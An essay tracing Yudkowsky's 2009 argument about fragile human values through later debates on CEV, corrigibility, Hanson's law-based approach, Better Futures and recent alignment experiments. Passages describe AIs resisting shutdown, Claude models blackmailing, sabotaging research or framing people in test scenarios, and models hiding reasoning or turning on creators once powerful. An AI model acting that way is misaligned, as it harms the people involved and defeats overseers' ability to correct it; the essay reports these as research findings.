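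Suppose the machine runs the scans as living people in a small sealed town, where they are happy but can't affect anything outside. This is much better than the crystal, because human values at least shape a town. It is also very close to the bittersweet ending Yudkowsky rejects. He wants human values to shape the future as a whole.

The opposite case, a good future without the values, is harder to construct. Suppose that by some fluke a machine with no interest in humans fills the galaxy with children who play, laugh and look after each other. Those children would have humour and sympathy, so their heads would again contain much of the pattern. We would also be using our own values to call the result good. A future that is good in Yudkowsky's sense therefore requires the values, even though they can survive without a good future. They help to produce it, make up part of what is good in it,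 and are the standard for judging it.

Later in the post, Yudkowsky returns to the pattern. He says that to have something to protect, you must be able to protect it as well as value it, and he calls the pattern his "battleground" for the better future. He wants it to keep improving by its own criteria, without being frozen or losing information at random. Something more powerful than human effort must then turn it into an actual future.

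One generation might come to see a custom as cruel because it has thought harder about the suffering the custom causes. It would be using a value it already had to correct a practice. Another generation might stop minding cruelty because of an error made when people edited their brains. Both generations may be pleased with the result, so their approval can't show which change was an improvement. The post offers no test for this, but one could ask, as in the 2004 proposal, whether the earlier people would have accepted the change once they understood the reasons for it.

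### Are compromise futures fake?

Yudkowsky dismisses partly good futures in a single bracketed sentence. He calls them "all fake" because at this level of difficulty "you steer precisely
or you crash", which means that such compromises are not available. He also argues that nobody should settle for less than a wonderful future, which assumes that people could have one instead.

Some invented numbers show what this claim requires. Let the best future be worth 1, and let p be the probability that a plan aimed at it succeeds. A compromise is worth c and succeeds with probability q, and failure is worth nothing in either case. The compromise is the better bet if

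c × q > p

If c is 0.3, q is 0.5 and p is 0.1, the compromise has an expected value of 0.15 and the ambitious plan 0.1, so compromising makes sense. If q is also 0.1, the compromise's expected value falls to 0.03 and there is no reason to choose it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on q being barely higher than p.

That is plausible for a machine that takes over completely. Leaving humans a pleasant Earth might mean giving up only a tiny share of the universe, but a paperclip maximizer has no reason to give up even that. Its builders would have to give it a goal that refers to humans and to what is pleasant for them, and the goal would have to stay intact as the machine grew more powerful. Builders who could do that might also be able to give it the goal of making the whole future good. But an instruction to leave one planet alone looks much simpler, and Yudkowsky doesn't show that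 it is nearly as hard to get right.

The claim is weaker still if no single machine wins, because rival powers might have to bargain with each other. *Three Worlds Collide* contains such a bargain. According to LessWrong Wiki, the Super Happy People propose a compromise, which humanity accepts in the "Normal Ending", while in the "True Ending" the crew of the human ship try to save humanity. The bargain is real within the story, though a reader may think it gives up too much.

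### Would everyone's wishes overlap?

Yudkowsky thinks that the potential for a happy future is already implicit in human values, and that someone has to read it out of people and make it real. He says this "might or might not be as simple as" an instruction to "superpose our extrapolated reflected equilibria". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method behind this phrase as testing parts of a belief system against its other parts and looking for coherence among as many of them as possible. A person reaches equilibrium when nothing more needs revising. Superposing people's equilibria presumably means overlaying them to see where they agree.

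These five words summarize coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He doesn't name the proposal here, and he calls it only "one way of looking at" what he is trying to do. His cause would be the same if this turned out to be the wrong method.

Commenters also discussed whether the equilibria would overlap at all. Nick Hay told Ian C. that political opponents don't threaten human values in the post's sense, because everyone stays human and nobody proposes neurosurgery. Z. M. Davis disagreed, saying that a convincing political argument also changes how a person's brain computes value, though by many orders of magnitude less than surgery would. Davis also didn't see how the proposal could disregard values that come from culture. Hay conceded the first point. On the second, he said that the obvious way to carry out the proposal would be to extrapolate from models of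 actual people, with no step that erased what they had learned from their culture. Davis replied that nobody had openly suggested such a step, but cautioned against assuming that extrapolated human values would converge.

Yudkowsky commented that, other things being equal, the more an extrapolation depends on what people currently believe and value, the less likely different people's equilibria are to overlap. Suppose that Anna was brought up to think eating pork is wrong and Ben to think eating beef is wrong. A procedure that keeps these convictions and works out their consequences will leave them in disagreement. One that keeps only some deeper concern behind both convictions, such as loyalty to the people who raised them, may lead them to agree, but on a conclusion that neither would recognise today. Programmers could therefore obtain agreement by choosing a procedure that discards whatever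 people disagree about, but it would then be doubtful whether the result was what those people wanted. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the comment how much of people's current beliefs and values the procedure should keep.

Later work in philosophy gives Davis some support. John Rawls, who named reflective equilibrium, never assumed that there was only one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modeled communities of agents who were each certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the agents deliberated, it was surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. The model can't establish how much real people have in common to begin with, but it shows that agreement doesn't follow automatically once everybody has thought things through.

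### A new AI or better brains

Yudkowsky saw two ways to create something powerful enough to bring about the future he wanted: editing existing brains or building a new AI that shared human values. He thought neither was easy, but he called building an AI the "safest and easiest and shortest way" because one designed cleanly and correctly should at least be able to get things completely right.

He had given most of his reasons a month earlier. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so a change that looks like an improvement may upset the rest. Williams syndrome, caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7, shrinks much of the brain but spares the frontal lobes. Children with the syndrome talk fluently and lack the normal fear of strangers, but some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon attributes some of the symptoms to frontal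 lobes that are too large relative to the rest of the brain. Yudkowsky concluded that enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes would not simply make that person cleverer, and that each additional change would take the brain further from the conditions in which it evolved to work.

In the February post's argument, the worst danger is that people who edit their own brains might not notice their goals shifting a little at a time. This drift is the random loss of information that Yudkowsky wants to prevent. He thought a well-designed AI could check each change to itself before making it, and could later help people modify their own minds slowly and safely.

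But his comparison is lopsided, because it sets a correctly designed AI against people who alter their brains without fully understanding them. In January he had been more even-handed, conceding that human enhancement has some chance of succeeding by trial and error, while an AI demands extremely precise knowledge. He also thought that a malfunctioning AI would mostly just kill everyone, whereas botched enhancement might produce insane gods who ruled over people in a permanent hell. Someone who finds the permanent hell far-fetched, or who doubts that anyone can design the AI correctly, has much less reason to share his preference.

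Yudkowsky calls Friendly AI "a major unsolved research problem". To solve it, he hopes to understand rationality so completely that he could build it outside himself. Until somebody has that understanding, he has to rely on ordinary human reasoning. This brings him back to the subject of *Something to Protect* and explains why he planned to write about rationality again the following Monday.

Yudkowsky also had a practical motive. In *And Say No More Of It*, he says he had spent years trying to launch a movement around the Singularity, the expected arrival of intelligence greater than human, but it had never attracted much support. He now hoped to help people become good reasoners first and recruit some of them afterwards. A commenter called Nominull objected that nobody can fully serve two purposes, because any choice made for the second will serve the first less well. Yudkowsky answered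 that Nominull should imagine agents who are imperfect reasoners and ask when pursuing a goal directly makes them worse at reaching it. His own rule was that anyone with an ulterior motive must serve the stated purpose faithfully, which meant caring about the community for its own sake and accepting that some members would never join his cause.

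## Changes of plan and disputes over the aim, 2009 to 2026

In February 2009 Yudkowsky thought the safest way to a wonderful future was to build a new AI, perhaps one that started from coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He later dropped CEV as a first step. On his page about CEV as an alignment target, he calls it too complicated for the first powerful AI anyone builds. He says a project might agree to use it for a second AI, but the first should probably just carry out limited tasks.

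By June 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that people could build even the limited machine safely. That month he published a list of reasons to expect disaster. *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle roughly any problem a human mind can.

The list distinguishes two approaches. One is a "CEV-style Sovereign", an AI that wants what our extrapolated selves would want and so can safely run the future without letting anyone stop it. Yudkowsky says human values are too complicated to teach a machine on the first try, let alone write down by hand. The other is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goals differ from theirs. He considers this approach less hopeless but still expects it to fail, because almost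 any goal, even fetching coffee, gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off before it has finished.

Yudkowsky doesn't think either problem is impossible in principle. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thinks a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it and try again.

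He also set a much lower bar for success. In 2009 he had refused to settle for anything less than a wonderful future. In the list, he says he would accept an AI that performs one enormous task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". The task would be to stop anyone else from building a disastrous AI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says he isn't proposing this, only indicating how powerful the AI would have to be.

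The low bar applies to the first machine and is little evidence of what Yudkowsky ultimately wants. He still describes failure as he did in 2009, as a sphere of probes that expands at nearly the speed of light and turns every galaxy it reaches into something of insignificant value.

According to the list, an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only postpone the disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely around the world. Yudkowsky soon began to campaign for a halt. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues for an international ban. The book suggests that humanity could use the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve the problem.

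In 2009, Yudkowsky saw a danger that the goals of altered brains might drift unnoticed, and that danger remains. He changed his mind about which route to take because he had become much more pessimistic about building the AI.

### Law instead of shared values

Robin Hanson never accepted that the future depends on giving machines the right values. He made his case in *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, after a workshop where most of the experts had agreed that robots' values were very important. He argued that people who had to leave their country and choose another to retire to would look for low prices, people they liked and protection from theft and violence, and probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

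Hanson thinks we should choose our robots in the same way. While they are about as capable as we are, we should want them to be productive partners who settle disputes by law. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be like retirees with no skills to sell, and will depend on them to respect our property. If they keep peace among themselves with the same law that protects our property, he expects our "retirement income" to buy us a comfortable, though not central, place from which to watch their strange world.

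In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers why our descendants would go on respecting the property of creatures too weak to defend it. He proposes entrenching the enforcement of contracts so deeply that our descendants would be afraid to violate it, because breaking some contracts might unravel others, including those that hold their own society together. He concedes that this might not work in every scenario.

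Yudkowsky objects in his list that superintelligences can verify each other's promises if they can read each other's code. Humans can't take part in such agreements, so he expects twenty superintelligences to cooperate under a law that keeps peace among themselves but doesn't cover us. Hanson's argument requires that they can't easily exclude humans without weakening the rules they rely on. That is plausible if they inherit our courts and contracts and grow more capable gradually, but much less so if they can quickly design a replacement.

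A commenter on Hanson's post asked why we shouldn't also give robots our other values if we can build them to value obeying the law. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues that trading with someone who wants other things is good for you, but that having an immensely capable partner who wants above all to please you would be far better. Hanson could answer that relying on law demands less of the builders, since they only have to make machines that keep agreements. This is an advantage if keeping agreements is easier to teach than the rest of human values.

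Even if everything works, Hanson's retirees end up much like the humans in the bittersweet ending that Yudkowsky rejected in 2009, who stay on Earth while robots leave for the stars. Hanson acknowledges in his Overcoming Bias post *Seek Peace, Not Values* that peace doesn't remove every reason for fear, because richer newcomers may outbid you for what you care about. He is more willing than Yudkowsky to accept that outcome.

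### Letting values change

Vladimir Nesov (2010) attacked this acceptance of value drift in *Value Deathism*. He quotes Hanson as finding it "ok (if not ideal)" for later generations to drift away from our values, just as we drifted away from those of earlier ones. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had likewise said that human values have always evolved and will keep evolving. Nesov compares both men to people who decide that death must be good because they can't avoid it. How bad something is doesn't depend on how hard it is to prevent. If future agents have different values, they won't make the future as good by our values as it could have been, and Nesov thinks this is equally true whether the values change overnight or over a thousand years.

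Several commenters thought he had confused different kinds of change. One pointed out that his ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest, but would probably change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. Another said he wanted future decisions to be made by people who had seen what the future was like. Yudkowsky's view would not count either case as a loss, because he wanted human values to keep improving by their own criteria. Nesov's argument is strongest against changes that the earlier people would still reject if they knew everything the later people know, though Hanson was prepared to tolerate some of those too.

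The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the wish for control in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He attributes to Yudkowsky a "deep atheism" that distrusts both nature and intelligence. On this view, nature is indifferent to us and a very intelligent mind could want anything, so somebody with good values has to steer the future. Carlsmith asks why this distrust should apply only to machines. If a small error in an AI's values ruins the future once the AI pursues them with enough power, then a small difference between two people's values might do the same. Each person would then have a reason to seize control before the other did.

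Yudkowsky has always rejected that conclusion, and CEV was his way of avoiding it. But CEV works only if people's extrapolated wishes overlap, as Z. M. Davis cautioned in 2009. The comparison between people and machines is also no longer purely hypothetical. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that choosing between the CEV of the language model Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human would be "a pretty close call". He would probably pick Claude, though he is very worried about future models.

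Carlsmith also argues that paperclip maximizers are objectionable because they kill people and take their property, not only because they value paperclips. Humans often live peacefully beside neighbours with very different values because they respect boundaries and tolerate each other. He wants us to extend some of that decency to AIs, though he doesn't think this makes AI safe. His argument resembles Hanson's case for law, except that Carlsmith values the decency for its own sake as well as for the peace it brings.

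In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares answered the suspicion that he and Yudkowsky simply prefer humans over other kinds of minds. He would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand, but he expects AIs to produce a desolate future with no fun in it. He thinks the wish to let many kinds of beings flourish is itself a human value, and that a mind built without it has no reason to acquire it. This argument is very close to the one in *Value is Fragile*, and the similarity suggests that MIRI's aim had changed far less than its plans.

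In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want. He argued that an AI might too, and that sparing humanity would take only a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. Soares doubted that an AI would care in the right way, because many motives that resemble kindness don't lead to people living as they wish. They disagree partly about how precisely someone has to aim to get even a modest result, and uncertainty on that point also weakened Yudkowsky's dismissal of compromise futures.

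### How narrow is the target?

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree with Yudkowsky that the future could be vastly better than the present. But Yudkowsky thought in 2009 that missing that target would lead to disaster, while they expect many futures to miss it and still be pleasant to live in.

They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future, roughly one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future F gets the value p if F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise:

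v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future is "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5. If a delightful world falls short of this, a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than that world. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it isn't intuitively obvious that the coin toss is better, and add that someone could rate the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take it.

Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, at peace, and with very little animal suffering. It could still contain an enormous mistake that its inhabitants don't notice. They might own digital minds that deserve rights. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter. Many of these choices have no option that is acceptable on every reasonable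 moral view.

In the authors' toy model, a future has five independent features, each scored at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their product. The average score of a feature is 0.5, but the average value of a future is only

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

About one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. If that is the best we can realistically hope for, only about 1.5 per cent of futures score even half that. The model shows how good averages can conceal low values, but the result depends on multiplying the features and on assuming that they vary independently and that nobody is trying to improve them.

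Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore ask which moral views would make the target wide. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to the best possible future, people would have to use most of those galaxies, and use them nearly as well as possible.

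Another view puts a ceiling on how much value humanity can add. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star already gets halfway to the ceiling, and that we score good and bad things separately on the same scale. A civilisation then spreads to all 10²² reachable stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for something terrible. That is one star's worth of bad things, so the total is at most

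1 − 0.5 = 0.5

and the civilisation is no longer mostly-great.

The target becomes wide if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then, if happiness elsewhere exactly offsets a million galaxies of misery, adding a single common-sense utopia makes the future mostly great. The paper calls this implausible. It is strange, but so is preferring a coin toss that risks extinction to a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people, and someone more confident that the coin toss is the wrong choice could reasonably accept the conclusion about misery. The paper also leaves out moral views on which some futures can't be compared.

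Low scores can make futures sound worse than they would be. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only about 1/100,000 of the best future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with that score may sound barren and hollow.

How much this should change what people do depends on their chances of surviving at all. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and would then get a future worth 10 per cent of the best. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add

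0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

while making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or 36 times as much. If we put the chance of survival at 5 per cent, closer to Yudkowsky's pessimism, the same sums give 0.095 and 0.045, and survival comes first. Someone can therefore share the hopes of the 2009 post and still work only on preventing extinction. MacAskill himself isn't sure that improving good futures should come first, mainly because he doesn't know how much anyone can do about them.

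### Could trade reach it?

A narrow target matters less if enough people aim at it. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to accept the correct moral view and act on it. They ask whether a minority who do could get most of what they want by trading with everyone else.

Suppose Ada wants a comfortable life near the Sun and doesn't care about distant galaxies, while Ben cares only about filling those galaxies with flourishing lives. Each owns half of everything. Ada gives Ben her galaxies in return for his share of the solar system, and both get almost all they want. If Ben's morality is correct, the future is close to the best possible even though he started with only half the resources. The same would be true if he had started with much less, as long as everyone else was like Ada.

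But Carla also wants the galaxies, to fill them with something Ben considers worthless. They may find a mixture they both like, but otherwise Ben has to give up part of what he values. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a ruler who already owns everything has no need to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect people with the right values to win a contest of force.

Threats could do even more damage. Dan might threaten to create a great deal of suffering unless Ben pays him, and might sometimes carry out the threat to show he means it. On the view that scores good and bad separately, one star system of suffering is enough to ruin an otherwise perfect universe. Trade would therefore need something like Hanson's law to prevent almost all extortion.

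This makes compromise more promising than it looked in 2009, but only once some of the people or machines with power want a good future. MacAskill would aim for "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish and society can work out where to go next. Like CEV, viatopia leaves the final goal open, but it puts no single machine in charge of finding it.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

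In 2009 the record of human values existed only in human brains. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and now contain at least a rough second copy. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett discussed what this means for the older arguments. Yudkowsky had once imagined a machine that, when you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, blows up the building and hurls her body clear. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could easily tell that this wasn't what you meant. Barnett argued that programmers therefore had something close to a usable function for judging outcomes as people do, and that MIRI's researchers should be more optimistic than before.

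Yudkowsky replied that he had always been talking about putting human values into an AI's preferences, which is different from putting them into its predictions. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He said his point was that people could now consult a model's judgements directly instead of writing out human values by hand, and that he wasn't accusing MIRI of predicting that AIs would fail to understand us. Consulting a model does remove one difficulty, but even a perfect record of human values doesn't improve the future if nobody uses it, and a model that can predict what we would approve of may not pursue it. The model's judgements might also fail when a much more powerful system searches for unusual outcomes that they rate highly.

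Anthropic has since tested how far training can turn knowledge of values into behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which Claude, the company's language model, could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1 per cent.

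The researchers then tried conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These were much less like the test, because the AI had no temptation of its own to resist. They worked just as well with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The last step in preparing the data was crucial. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

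In a separate experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which is the distinction Yudkowsky insisted on. A measurable gap persisted even in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

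Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical training on how to behave could develop different values, depending on which description of their intended values they had been given beforehand. Good behaviour in the training examples therefore doesn't settle which values a model will carry into a new situation, though developers who know what to look for can influence them.

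These results are evidence that training can teach a model something about values that applies beyond the cases it has seen. They don't cover the harder case in Yudkowsky's list, in which an AI behaves well while weak and fails only when it becomes powerful enough to defeat its creators. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful actions their tests miss, and that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem.

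In December 2026, Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account of the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). His team studies what happens inside the models, and he reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want to know why it behaved well will therefore learn less from what it writes.

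AI may help with some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those that 28 experienced human researchers produced in up to eight hours, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure their progress because all ten faults already had public benchmarks, but no benchmark exists for a part of human value that everyone has forgotten to list.
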